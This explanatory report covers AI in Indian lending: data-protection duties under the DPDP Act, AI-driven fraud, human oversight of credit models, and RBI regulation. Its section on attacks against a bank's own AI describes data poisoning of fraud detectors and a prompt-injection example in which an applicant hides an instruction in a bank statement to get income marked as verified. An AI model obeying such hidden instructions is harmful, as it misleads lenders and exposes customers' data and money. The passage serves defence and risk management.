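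Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm produces all the results. A regulator could examine one widely used credit model thoroughly instead of checking fifty superficially. But the supplier would have to let the regulator inspect the model, and the regulator would have to inspect it again after each important update. Any fault the regulator missed would be present at every lender using the model.

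Firms can sometimes share information without relying on a single assessment. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, an algorithm that averaged many independent assessments chose better candidates than firms using those assessments separately, and both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. Lenders could pool several credit models in the same way, though someone would have to pay to build and maintain them all. Competition is another check, because a lender can profit by finding good borrowers whom the common model overlooks. Indian fintechs did something similar when they lent to first-time borrowers whom banks had passed over.

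### India's proposed common systems

In August 2025 the FREE-AI committee recommended that India share more AI resources, including a public store of standardised financial data, a place to test AI systems before launch, and computing power that small lenders could rent as needed. It suggested the RBI consider setting aside ₹5,000 crore (₹50 billion) for shared infrastructure and innovation, plus ₹1,000 crore a year for five years. It also wanted Indian AI models for finance that institutions could use as a public good.

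The committee had good reasons. Large banks hold far more data than small ones, and general-purpose language models learn mostly from English and Western material. A model that handles Marathi or Bhojpuri badly is little use to a rural lender, and a foreign supplier may have no commercial reason to improve it. The committee also thought relying on foreign providers for core financial models could make the whole system vulnerable. Indian models would better protect lenders if a foreign company withdrew its service or changed its terms.

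The committee went too far, though, in saying that home-grown models would avoid third-party risks. A model built by an Indian industry body is still a third party's model to the bank that uses it. If most small lenders adapted the same base model to their own customers, they could all still inherit its faults. The committee warned about herding among similar models earlier in its report, but did not apply that warning to its own proposal.

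The committee's proposals carry different amounts of this risk. Rented computing power is the safest, because lenders can run different models on the same machines. A failure could still stop many small lenders at once, so they would need a backup for urgent work. A common data store is riskier, as the false records in the five-lender example show, although the committee asked for common validation standards and regular updates. A common model for credit decisions would be the riskiest.

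Some of the committee's other ideas would limit the danger. It suggested small models, each built for one language, task and type of finance, such as answering questions in Marathi about credit for small firms. A fault in one of these would affect fewer people than a fault in a national model. It also suggested that the industry might release its own base models, which could give lenders several to choose from. If developers publish a model's internal numbers, a lender can keep a copy on its own computers and test an update before accepting it.

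The committee also proposed that RBI subsidiaries could build the base models. One subsidiary already supplies banks with the fraud tool MuleHunter.ai. RBI examiners might find it awkward to tell a bank that a subsidiary's model is faulty or that the bank relies on it too heavily. An outside body could validate such models and publish the results, so lenders would not have to take the RBI's involvement as proof of quality.

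## How does AI change the risks to customers' data and money?

A lender that uses an outside supplier's model often has to send that supplier its customers' records. Swaminathan listed misuse of data and cyber risk separately, as his third and fifth concerns, but together they can expose a customer's account to fraud. A fraudster with a copy of someone's loan file knows the lender's name, the size of the loan and the date of the next instalment, and can sound very much like the lender. AI gives lenders reasons to collect and keep more of these files, and makes them cheaper for fraudsters to exploit.

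### One loan application, from collection to deletion

Suppose a tailor applies through a lender's app for a ₹50,000 loan to buy a sewing machine. The main Indian law covering the tailor's data is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. Most of the duties it imposes don't start until May 2027, so this example describes what the lender must do for the tailor from then on.

The lender must first give the tailor a notice that states what data it wants and why, and explains how to withdraw consent and complain. The tailor can read the notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution. Under *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023), consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. In the Act's example, a telemedicine app asks for a patient's phone contacts.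 Even if the patient agrees, the consent doesn't cover the contacts, because the app can provide its service without them.

AI makes it harder to say which data is necessary for a loan. A loan officer has no use for a list of the apps on the tailor's phone, but a model may predict default slightly better with it, as the 2020 phone-data study found. The lender can then argue that it needs the list to assess the risk. The telemedicine example points to a stricter reading, since the lender could assess the loan without the list, only less accurately. Nobody can rule on this until 2027. The RBI has already barred loan apps from reading contacts and call logs. A ban like this is easier to enforce than a test of necessity, because nobody has to argue about how much accuracy an item adds.

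The next principle, *purpose limitation*, matters if the lender wants to use the tailor's file to train the next version of its credit model after granting the loan. If the notice mentioned only assessing the tailor's application, the consent seems not to cover training a model that will assess other people. The lender could add training to the notice, but consent has to be unconditional, which may mean that the lender can't refuse a loan to someone who objects to the training. The Act exempts research and statistics, provided that nobody uses the data to make a decision specific to an individual. This exemption fits a credit model badly because lenders use the model to make decisions about individuals, though a lender might argue that these are not the individuals whose data trained it.

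Fraud detection has a much wider exemption. A bank that processes data to prevent or detect an offence doesn't need the customer's consent, which is sensible because criminals would refuse it. The exemption also removes the customer's rights to see and correct the data. If a fraud model wrongly flags a customer's account, the customer may therefore be unable to use the Act to find out which record caused the error.

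Meanwhile, the lender has sent the tailor's bank statement to an outside company, whose language model extracts the income figures. The lender needs a valid contract with this company and remains responsible for how it handles the data on the lender's behalf, whatever the contract says. If the company also kept the statement to train its own models, it would be deciding for itself how to use the data, and would arguably need to get the tailor's consent itself. It would be worse if an employee pasted the statement into a public chatbot with no contract in place. The tailor has a right to know which organisations received the data, but the lender couldn't disclose that the chatbot's provider had received it if it didn't know what the employee had done.

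*Access control* determines who inside the lender can open the file. In an older system, an employee opens one customer's record at a time, and the system logs it. An AI assistant that answers staff questions may search every document the lender holds. Unless the assistant checks what each employee is allowed to see, a trainee in another city could ask about the tailor's income and get an answer. The lender can prevent this by running each search with the employee's permissions and logging the question.

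The lender must also erase the data, and make its suppliers do the same, once the purpose has ended or the tailor withdraws consent. It can keep any data that another law requires it to keep. India Code's text gives the example of a bank that must keep a customer's identity records for ten years after the account closes.

If the lender had refused the tailor, it would have had much less reason to keep the file. But a lender needs refused applications to check whether its model wrongly refuses good applicants, and it can't reconstruct a disputed decision without the data behind it. Strict deletion can therefore prevent the checks that protect applicants from a bad model. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full file for a fixed period in case of a complaint, then remove names and account numbers and use the rest for fairness tests. That still carries some risk, because in a small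 town an occupation, an age and a loan amount may be enough to identify someone.

### What the model remembers

Erasing a record from a database doesn't remove its effect on a model the lender has already trained. This hardly matters for a scorecard, because one borrower among 50,000 shifts a few numbers by tiny amounts, and nobody could identify the borrower from those numbers.

Language models sometimes memorise passages of their training text. If a bank trained one on customers' emails and loan documents, the model might later reproduce an address or account number for someone with no right to see it. The bank could remove the email or document containing that detail and retrain the model, but retraining a large language model costs far more than refitting a scorecard.

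The Act doesn't mention trained models, but it defines personal data as any data about an identifiable individual. A model that can produce the tailor's account number seems to fit that definition, while the points in a scorecard don't. A bank can avoid most of the problem by keeping customers' records out of training and letting the model look them up as needed. Deleting a record then leaves no copy in the model.

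### The law's timetable

The government published the rules under the Act in November 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025). It is bringing the law into force in three stages, which Kochar (2026), in *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act And The DPDP Rules, 2025*, sets out:

- From 13 November 2025, the provisions that create the Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints and impose penalties.
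- From 13 November 2026, registration of *consent managers*, platforms on which people can give, review and withdraw their consents in one place.
- From May 2027, nearly everything that matters to the tailor: notice, consent, security, erasure, the rights of individuals, and the penalties.

Lawyers disagree by a day about when the last stage takes effect. Mondaq's *DPDP Act And Rules 2025* (2026) gives 13 May, while Majmudar & Partners' *India's New Privacy Regime* (2026) gives 14 May and says that older, narrower rules apply until then. The new rules will require encryption, access controls and logs that go back at least a year. After a breach, a lender must tell the people affected and the Board, and give the Board details within 72 hours.

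The Board is behind schedule. The ministry in charge advertised for a chairperson and four members in May 2026, but all five posts were still empty on 1 August, according to LiveLaw's *Compliance Without Court* (2026). In *DPDP Dilemma*, Verma (2026) was still questioning the Board's readiness in November, when consent managers could start applying to it for registration. If the posts stay empty, nobody will be able to enforce the rights the tailor will have in May.

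The penalties are heaviest for leaks. A lender can be fined up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion) for failing to take reasonable security precautions and up to ₹200 crore for hiding a breach. The maximum for most other violations, apparently including training a model on data without consent, is ₹50 crore. A large lender might accept that fine in exchange for a better model, especially since customers are much less likely to discover misuse in training than a leak.

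The Act also does not address some of Swaminathan's concerns. He called financial data among the most sensitive kinds of personal information, but the new law drops the old category of sensitive data, so financial data gets the same basic protection as other personal data. The government can place extra duties on organisations that hold large or sensitive collections of data, including yearly impact assessments, audits and checks on the risks of their algorithms. An October order clarified the audit duties, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026). The government can also exempt start-ups from the duties on notice, accuracy, erasure and access, and many app-based lenders began as start-ups.

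The Act also does not give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Its closest provision is a duty to ensure that data to be used in a decision about someone is complete, accurate and consistent. The tailor could rely on this duty if a false record of default led to a refusal, but not if the refusal resulted from a model's poor assessment of correct records.

### The RBI's draft on data governance

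On 15 July 2026 the RBI published its own draft Guidance on Regulatory Expectations for Data Governance. It covers every kind of data at banks, NBFCs and credit bureaus, and would apply alongside the Act. The comment period ended on 17 August, according to NDTV Profit's *RBI Proposes Strict Data Governance Norms For Banks, NBFCs To Mitigate Risks* (2026), and the RBI does not appear to have issued a final version.

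The most useful proposal for AI is to label data. Mondaq's *Data, Domains And Discipline* (2026) explains that an institution would have to record each piece of data's source, purpose, permitted use and retention period when first capturing it. The label would stay with the data as it moved between systems, and staff would update it whenever they combined the data or used it to generate something new. A developer who found the tailor's bank statement in a training set would then see that the lender had collected it only to assess one loan. Most institutions in the RBI's 2025 survey had no system for tracing where their data came from, so labelling it would take them a great deal of work.

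Institutions would also stay responsible for data they share. Saha reports in *RBI proposes stricter data governance framework for banks, NBFCs* that they would need to control how outsiders use and delete it, taking account of the customer's consent, and prevent unauthorised reuse. Data that institutions buy would have to meet the same standards as their own. Mondaq expects fintechs that sell social media or device data for credit scoring to face closer checks as a result.

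The draft would also have a "data owner" approve how staff use and share data in one area, such as customer records, and a "data custodian" run the access controls and disposal, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to appoint data owners, data stewards, data custodians*. This division of duties is more detailed than what Swaminathan's lecture offered or what the Act requires of most firms. The RBI already has examiners who can ask to see the results, whereas the Data Protection Board has not begun hearing complaints.

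### Attacks that use AI

Swaminathan devoted four sentences to cyber risk. In September, fellow deputy governor Rohit Jain said that attackers increasingly use AI to scale up impersonation and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money), according to Mint's *Govern AI before scaling it*.

The number of people AI can contact matters more than how persuasive each message is. Suppose a human caller tries 50 people a day and deceives one in 500, which is one victim every ten days. Software that contacts 5,000 people a day would deceive two people daily even if it were only a fifth as persuasive. It can also write fluent Tamil or Marathi, so customers can no longer rely on clumsy language to identify a fraudster.

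Deepfakes can undermine identity checks that rely on a voice or face, such as a parent recognising a son's voice on the telephone or a bank checking a customer's face on a video call. Indian banks identify some new customers by live video, so a convincing fake face could help a criminal open an account in someone else's name and use it to receive stolen money.

None of this measures how much Indian customers have lost to AI. Banks and national development lenders reported 63,315 frauds of ₹1 lakh or more involving cards, internet banking and digital payments between April 2014 and December 2024, with losses of ₹733.26 crore, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Issues Final Norms, Bars Mandatory Digital Banking for Other Services* (2025). The average loss of about ₹116,000 is oddly close to the ₹100,000 minimum, given how much fraud losses normally vary. The total may exclude money that banks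 recovered, or rest on some other narrower count. It certainly excludes every fraud below ₹1 lakh.

No part of that total can be attributed to AI. Most of the period came before convincing AI text and voices were widely available, and the categories describe how the money moved, not how the fraudster persuaded the victim. Victims often couldn't tell whether AI was used, because a well-written message looks the same whether a person or a program wrote it. Banks could collect some of this information by asking victims whether they had heard a familiar voice or seen a familiar face, though this would identify only some cases. It is plausible that AI is increasing fraud in India, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

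### Stronger hacking models since April

AI can also help attackers find and exploit flaws in software. In April 2026, the month of the lecture, the American AI company Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than its predecessors.

Holding back one model can give defenders only a limited head start, because other developers may build models with similar abilities. If one of them publishes its model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it privately, with no supplier watching for misuse.

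Against this, Swaminathan's remark that attackers could "probe systems more effectively" looks mild. He was right about the risk but gave no sense of how soon it would matter. The RBI was more urgent in private, and in April it gave banks two months to review their cybersecurity gaps. In September, Jain told banks to deal with old systems, fix weaknesses in order of severity and practise recovering from an attack. These instructions are familiar, but a bank that takes three months to repair a known flaw is in more danger when attackers can exploit it in days.

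For an individual customer, the change may be smaller than it sounds, because a fraudster who talks someone into sending money doesn't need to break into the bank. AI models that are better at hacking mainly increase the chance of an outage or a large theft of records. Fraudsters could then use the stolen records to make their phone calls more convincing.

### Attacks on a bank's own AI

A bank that uses AI also gives attackers a new target. They can corrupt the data a model learns from, an attack called *data poisoning*. A fraud detector learns from past transactions that staff have marked as honest or fraudulent. If criminals get enough of their own activity marked as honest, the detector learns to ignore it. When banks pool their reports, as they would in the RBI's planned payment registry, bad entries from one bank could mislead the others.

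Attackers can also use *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that the bank's model will read. A language model receives both its instructions and the document it is processing as text, and it can't always distinguish between them. An applicant might upload a statement containing an instruction to describe the income as verified, which a human reader would overlook but the model would follow.

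The damage a hidden instruction can cause depends on what the bank lets the model do. It may do little harm if the model only copies figures and ordinary software checks that they add up, but it could expose data or move money if the model can open other customers' files or make payments. The bank should give the model only the access the task needs and require a separate check before any payment.

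Swaminathan didn't mention attacks of this kind, but in August Governor Malhotra included "adversarial vulnerabilities" in his list of risks, Retail Banker International reports. The RBI's December guidance on model risk adds safeguards for models that generate content or act on their own, according to Business Standard's *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (2026).

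### Defences, with and without AI

Banks also use AI to defend customers. Jain mentioned using it to detect threats, study customers' behaviour and respond to incidents automatically. In March the government was promoting wider use of AI in fraud analysis, according to the Press Information Bureau's *RBI Strengthens Framework on Unauthorised Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026). Measured results are scarce. The best-known Indian figure is still MuleHunter.ai's 20,000 mule accounts a month, but it doesn't show how much stolen money banks froze in time, which is what victims care about.

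Some protections against fraud don't depend on spotting it. *RBI looks to arm customers with a 'stop switch' for digital payments* (Panda, 2026) describes several that the RBI proposed on 23 November 2026. Customers could cap the size of their payments, turn off channels they don't use, and press a "stop switch" that blocks new outgoing payments while loan instalments and existing standing orders continue. New customers would start with digital payments turned off. For the first 24 hours after a customer turned a channel on, the bank would limit the total they could send through it.

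The draft would also let a customer name a trusted person to approve transfers above an amount the customer chooses. This check works the same way whether a scammer clones a relative's voice with AI or mimics it. Suppose a retired teacher sets the limit at ₹50,000 and names her daughter. A caller using a clone of her son's voice claims he has had an accident and asks for ₹200,000, and the teacher starts a bank transfer. The daughter isn't under pressure from the caller, so she can ring her brother to check the story. If she rejects the payment or doesn't approve it within an hour, the bank cancels it.

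But if the teacher pays through UPI, the daughter never hears about it, because the draft exempts UPI payments and payments to merchants from this check. This is a large gap because so many people in India pay through UPI. The RBI also dropped an earlier idea of delaying certain high-value transfers by an hour, which would have helped people who have nobody to name. UPI still has payment limits, but a customer who believes the caller may well agree to raise them.

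In June the RBI strengthened its limits on how much of the loss customers bear when prevention fails, and the November draft would widen the definition of a bank's negligence to include security breaches, system faults and collusion by staff, according to The Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* (2026). Customers already win some of these disputes. Business Today's *RBI proposes stronger digital payment safeguards* (2026) describes a pensioner in Indore who lost ₹1.31 lakh after a State Bank of India branch downloaded a certificate from an unsafe website. In October a consumer commission ordered the bank and a private lender to refund the money because they couldn't show that the customer had authorised the payments.

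That burden of proof will matter more as voices and faces become easier to fake. The RBI is taking comments until 14 December and proposes to start most of the new rules on 1 July 2027. Some negligence clauses could apply from 1 January, according to Sakshi's Telugu report *ఆన్లైన్ బ్యాంకింగ్ మోసాలకు ఆర్బీఐ అస్త్రం* (2026).

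## What does it take for humans to be accountable for a model's decision?

The pensioner in Indore won an order for a refund, which settled who should pay. Two separate questions are whether a particular employee should have prevented the theft and whether anyone could have stopped the payments. These questions also arise when a model makes a decision. Swaminathan said a lender cannot outsource responsibility "to an algorithm, a vendor or a platform", and he could have meant any of three things. *Liability* means the institution pays for the harm. *Responsibility* means a named person answers for the system. *Human oversight* means people can review the system's decisions and change them.

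### One refused loan

Suppose a caterer asks a bank for ₹200,000 to buy equipment before the wedding season. The bank's credit model counts a default by someone else with the same name against the caterer and rejects the loan.

A bank can accept liability and do nothing else. It compensates the caterer after a complaint, but no employee is in charge of the model and branch staff can't change its decisions. The name-matching stays faulty, and the bank keeps compensating customers who complain.

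Another bank might make its head of retail lending answerable for the model. That person has to explain the error to the board and get the matching fixed. The caterer still doesn't get the loan if nobody has the power to reverse the refusal, or any compensation if the bank doesn't offer it to people it refuses.

At a third bank, a branch officer can overrule the model. The officer compares dates of birth, sees that the default belongs to someone else and approves the loan. But nobody is responsible for the model, so the officer has no one to report the error to, and the model makes the same mistake at other branches. If the approval comes after the wedding season, the bank doesn't compensate the borrower for the lost business.

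The FREE-AI committee wanted all three kinds of accountability but dealt with them in different places. Under its principles, humans have final authority and can override AI, and institutions should assign accountability clearly. The April lecture was firmest about the institution's own duty. The bank can't send the caterer to its software supplier, but it may recover the money from the supplier later if their contract allows.

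Naming someone as accountable achieves little if it is the wrong person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called *tracing*, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a human who understood the system and could influence it. Naming a compliance officer who signs a form every year but can't delay a launch wouldn't meet this condition, nor would naming a head of lending who could switch the model off but doesn't know what data it uses. A large bank will probably need to name one person for the decision to use the model, one for its validation, and one for each individual review. It should record these names before the launch, because after a failure each person can plausibly blame the others.

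### Who pays, and when should the regulator punish?

Under Recommendation 8 of the FREE-AI report, a lender would have to compensate customers in full for their losses. But the RBI would treat a first or one-off failure more leniently if the lender had followed safeguards such as reporting incidents, finding their root causes, arranging independent audits and *red teaming* (deliberately trying to make a system fail). The lender would also get a reasonable chance to correct the problem. This leniency would not cover repeated breaches, gross negligence or a failure to fix known problems, for which penalties would depend on the seriousness of the case.

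The RBI committee argued that if regulators punished every mistake, developers would restrict AI so heavily that it lost much of its value. A lender that fears a penalty might keep rejecting borrowers with little credit history rather than try a model that could reach them. It might also hide its failures. Under the proposal, a lender that conceals an incident loses its claim to leniency, so reporting the incident is safer.

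Forgiving a first failure weakens deterrence, because a lender that expects to be forgiven once has less reason to find the fault before launch. A model's first failure can affect thousands of people. It is also unclear what counts as a first failure, since a bank with 30 models could have 30 of them if each model is counted separately.

The duty to compensate keeps some pressure on the bank, but only if customers can prove a loss. The caterer would need to show that the bank would have made the loan without the error. The best proof is to rerun the application without the other person's default, which only the bank can do, and only if it kept the records. The caterer would also need to show how much the error cost. If the caterer borrowed the ₹200,000 elsewhere for a year at 30 per cent instead of the bank's 18 per cent, and repaid it all at the end, the extra interest was ₹24,000. The profit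 on weddings the caterer had to turn down is much harder to prove. Losses from a wrongly frozen account are usually easier to prove, because the customer at least has a record of the sum and the dates.

Some wrong refusals shouldn't lead to compensation. A credit model estimates probabilities, so even a good one refuses some people who would have repaid. Nobody can identify most of these people, and no lender could afford to compensate them all. The committee justified leniency on the grounds that AI is probabilistic, but it didn't distinguish these unavoidable errors from faults such as a mismatched name. Full compensation makes sense for faults and for unlawful discrimination.

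Even for faults, a lender may pay little. Suppose the name-matching error led to 10,000 wrong refusals, each costing the applicant ₹24,000. If only 50 people work out what happened and claim, the lender pays ₹1.2 million, far less than the ₹5 million a year assumed earlier for validating and monitoring a model. If it has to find and pay everyone, it pays ₹240 million. Supervisors could therefore be lenient only if the lender searches its records for everyone the fault affected and tells them.

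### Where the human stands

People who write about oversight usually distinguish three arrangements:

- With a *human in the loop*, a person takes part in each decision before it has any effect.
- With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.
- With a *human in command*, someone decides whether, when and how the institution uses the system, and can stop it altogether.

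*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) rates loan approval as high-risk and recommends a human in command. In its example, that person is also in the loop. A loan officer or risk manager reviews the model's recommendations and can make exceptions, such as for an applicant who recently changed jobs. They can also pause the model if they find systematic bias.

An invented example shows why a bank would want both reviewers and someone in command of the model. A model refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. If reviewers catch a fifth of the errors, they help 100 people and 400 remain wrongly refused. Suppose mismatched names caused 60 of the 100 errors they caught. Someone in command can order a repair and rerun all the refusals. If mismatched names also caused 60 per cent of the errors the reviewers missed, the repair helps another 240 people. In this example, the reviewers' corrections help more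 people as evidence of a fault in the model than as individual fixes, but only if somebody collects them.

### Accepting the model's mistakes

Reviewers may well miss four out of five errors. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they thought well of AI.

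The evidence that professionals behave this way in their own jobs is less certain. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people per small task and so rewards speed. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing work that fitted their jobs, and similar studies that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it. A loan officer with a stake in the outcome may therefore be more careful than these experiments suggest, but a clerk with a quota of files to clear has much the same incentive to hurry as the Mechanical Turk workers.

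Rushed reviews also hurt some applicants more than others. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, studied how bank loan officers screened retail applications as their workload rose and fell for reasons largely outside their control. When officers were busier, they spent half as long on applicants from less favoured social or economic backgrounds, and approval rates for this group fell by about 40 per cent. Favoured applicants were not affected. The figures come from a draft, and the study was not about reviewing a model's output, but the same people might lose out if a bank gives its reviewers too many files.

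### Overruling the model

Reviewers can also do harm by disagreeing with the model. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

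Some participants had no AI. Others had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third group had a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as participants with the fair model followed theirs.

Neither group followed the advice closely. Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. The advice still changed which applicants were disadvantaged. Participants without AI somewhat favoured women, those with the fair model showed no gender gap, and those with the generic model discriminated against women. With either model, participants' own preferences still affected their choices.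 The stakes were a few euros and nobody was deciding on an actual bank loan, but the result suggests that a reviewer can often disagree with a model and still be influenced by its bias.

Bonuses tied to loan repayment can make reviewers less willing to look for bias. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from an American lender. When an explanation showed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, they were more likely to overrule it. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they still wanted the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. A bank that pays reviewers only for low defaults may discourage them from checking whether its AI is biased.

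A lender also cannot assume that people decide better on their own. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American car lender that randomly assigned each application to a machine or to human underwriters. The machine's loans made 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on the risky and complex ones that a bank would normally send to a person.

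### When overrides help

People working with a model can make better decisions than either would alone if they disagree with it selectively. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had evaluators assess loan applications with an algorithm, varying how much they knew about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. The evaluators helped most when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other, for example if it counted a steady income in an applicant's favour but also treated income as a warning sign.

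Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing the reasons helped evaluators choose better cases in which to disagree, though they did not disagree much more often. They refused fewer good applicants without significantly increasing risky approvals, but too much disagreement made decisions worse. An earlier experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta, reported in *Machine + Man* (2019), had a similar result. They gave half of a group of business lenders a slider for adjusting a machine's credit score, and these lenders reduced their credit risk more than the rest.

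The most detailed evidence comes from a small-business lender in China. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. Before each decision, an officer read the AI's recommendation and talked to the applicant online, typically for half an hour. The AI had recommended refusing 61 per cent of these loans.

The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, against an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's terms. Most of the difference came from lending larger sums. In about 43 per cent of cases, the officers' changes reduced profit. Officers added the most profit when they had learned something the AI didn't know, such as whether a borrower's children would help with repayments. They added less during the busiest hours and around holidays. Officers who had approved fewer loans than their colleagues also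 added less, as did those from the borrower's home town. Shared background helped, however, at the Indian bank that rotated its officers, where borrowers of the officer's own caste or religion repaid better.

Halfway through the year, the Chinese lender began to judge its officers on defaults as well as on the number of loans. Favouritism towards people from home then did less damage, but distrust of the AI and tiredness did more. The study could only estimate the AI's profits, because nobody made those loans on the AI's terms. It also can't show how many good borrowers the officers turned away, because the lender could not keep data on rejected applicants.

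### A reviewer who only takes the blame

Critics of human oversight say it can leave a person taking the blame for a system they never really controlled. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors later charged the operator, not Uber.

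A bank could do something similar by putting a clerk's name on every refusal. If the clerk has to review 200 files an hour, the signature gives the bank someone to discipline but adds no protection for applicants.

Oversight becomes more than this only if the bank pays for reviewers' time. If reviewers spent half an hour on each of the 10,000 refusals, as the Chinese officers did on their cases, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half employees for a year. At two minutes per refusal, one employee could finish in about two months, but would hardly have time to look at the bank statements.

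A bank can save time by concentrating human review on cases where the model is unsure. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues compare two ways of doing this: the lender can hide an uncertain prediction and let the officer decide alone, or show it with a warning. They prefer the warning for reasons of British law, but are not sure that it improves decisions. Models tend to be least certain about groups with little data, so applicants from these groups would get most of the warnings. A warning might lead an officer to look harder at an application, or to refuse someone the model would have approved.

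Training should include the results of past decisions. Participants in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether they had been right. Officers rarely get this feedback on refusals, which leave no repayment record, but an officer who overrules a refusal will hear about it if the borrower defaults. Authority to override is of little use if using it can only hurt the officer's career. A bank can reduce this risk by judging officers on all their overrides together rather than on one that went bad.

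The labelling experiment suggests that reviewers will let errors through if agreeing with the model takes one click and disagreeing takes a written justification. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers for a reason whether they agree or disagree, having them form their own view before they see the model's output, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Forming a view first loses most of the time the model saves, so a bank might require it only for a random sample of files.

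Banks should also measure how often reviewers override the model, but the rate alone can mislead. For example, two teams might each review the same 10,000 refusals, 500 of them wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals corrected | 100 | 250 |
| Sound refusals overturned | 190 | 40 |
| Override rate | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 34% | 86% |
| Wrong refusals remaining | 400 | 250 |

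Each team overrides 290 decisions. Team A does more harm than good by that count, since it approves 190 people the bank was right to refuse and only 100 it was wrong to refuse. An override rate near zero would suggest that reviewers accept every model decision, but a higher rate doesn't show that they review well. To test them, the bank could slip in files with known errors, such as another person's default listed under the applicant's name, and count how many the reviewers catch.

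Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief on the European Union's AI law that authorities should require tests of human oversight, and that nobody should rely on oversight where tests show that it fails. For a bank, that would mean repairing the model, using a simpler one or keeping the decision with people, rather than adding another sign-off.

### Agents that act too fast to review

An *AI agent* carries out a series of steps by itself, such as checking documents, approving a loan and sending the money. The FREE-AI committee would let agents handle some routine or low-risk tasks alone, but it called human oversight critical for anything riskier. It classed agents that make financial decisions or move customers' money as high-risk. Lenders would have to define which tasks an agent may do alone, and would be liable for its actions.

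A person can't approve each step if the agent takes thousands of them a minute. Even a human on the loop may be too slow. Imagine that an agent screening payments goes wrong after an update and blocks 50 honest payments a second. An employee who shuts it down after five minutes has done well, but the agent has already blocked 15,000 payments. If ordinary software pauses the agent whenever it blocks 500 payments in a minute, the damage stops after ten seconds. The agent must not be able to change that limit.

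Human judgement then has to come earlier, when someone sets the agent's limits and decides what it may access. It would be unfair to blame the first 500 payments on the employee watching the screen. The person to question is whoever approved the update and chose 500 as the limit.

Banks can also give an AI agent less freedom over actions that are harder to undo. The agent might hold a suspicious payment for a few minutes on its own, but need a person's approval to close an account or send a large sum abroad. The RBI committee also wanted staff to be able to shut an AI system down instantly if it risks significant harm. A shutdown can protect other customers, but it doesn't recover money already sent to a fraudster.

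Reviewers need a record of every step an agent took as well as its final decision, including the data it used and any other system it called. For example, the agent may have misread a bank statement in the second of 20 steps and acted sensibly on the wrong figure from then on. The committee also warned that simple tasks can combine into complex, unintended results.

The committee's rule on liability covers agents that a lender deploys. A customer might instead get an agent from a technology company and let it make payments from their bank account. If a fraudster tricks that agent, the bank can argue that the customer authorised it to pay, and the RBI may not regulate the technology company. No one at the bank chose or tested the agent, and the bank's ordinary payment limits may be the only control.

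## What has the RBI asked of banks, before and since the speech?

A careful lender could adopt most of the checks described so far voluntarily. In 2024 the RBI began drafting expectations for credit models only, and in June 2026 it proposed extending them to every kind of model. It issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. Over those two years the RBI expanded its expectations to cover many more models but became less strict about how, and by when, lenders should check them.

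### The 2024 draft on credit models

In August 2024 the RBI asked for comments on a draft circular, *Regulatory Principles for Management of Model Risks in Credit*. It covered any quantitative method that a lender used to choose borrowers, price loans or estimate how much money to set aside for bad ones. It did not mention AI, but its definition of a model was broad enough to include machine-learning models.

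Under the draft, a lender's board would approve a policy on models. The board's risk management committee, or another board committee, would approve each credit model and every later change to its inputs or assumptions. People independent of the developers would validate each model, including checking it for bias, before the lender used it and at least once a year afterwards. Employees who overrode a model on subjective grounds would have to document the override in a form an auditor could check.

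The RBI meant the circular to bind lenders. It cited its powers under the Banking Regulation Act and two other laws, wrote "shall" rather than "should", and planned to bring the rules into force within three months of issuing them. Lenders would have had six months to validate the models they already used. The rules would also have let the RBI send outside experts to test a lender's model, including one from a supplier.

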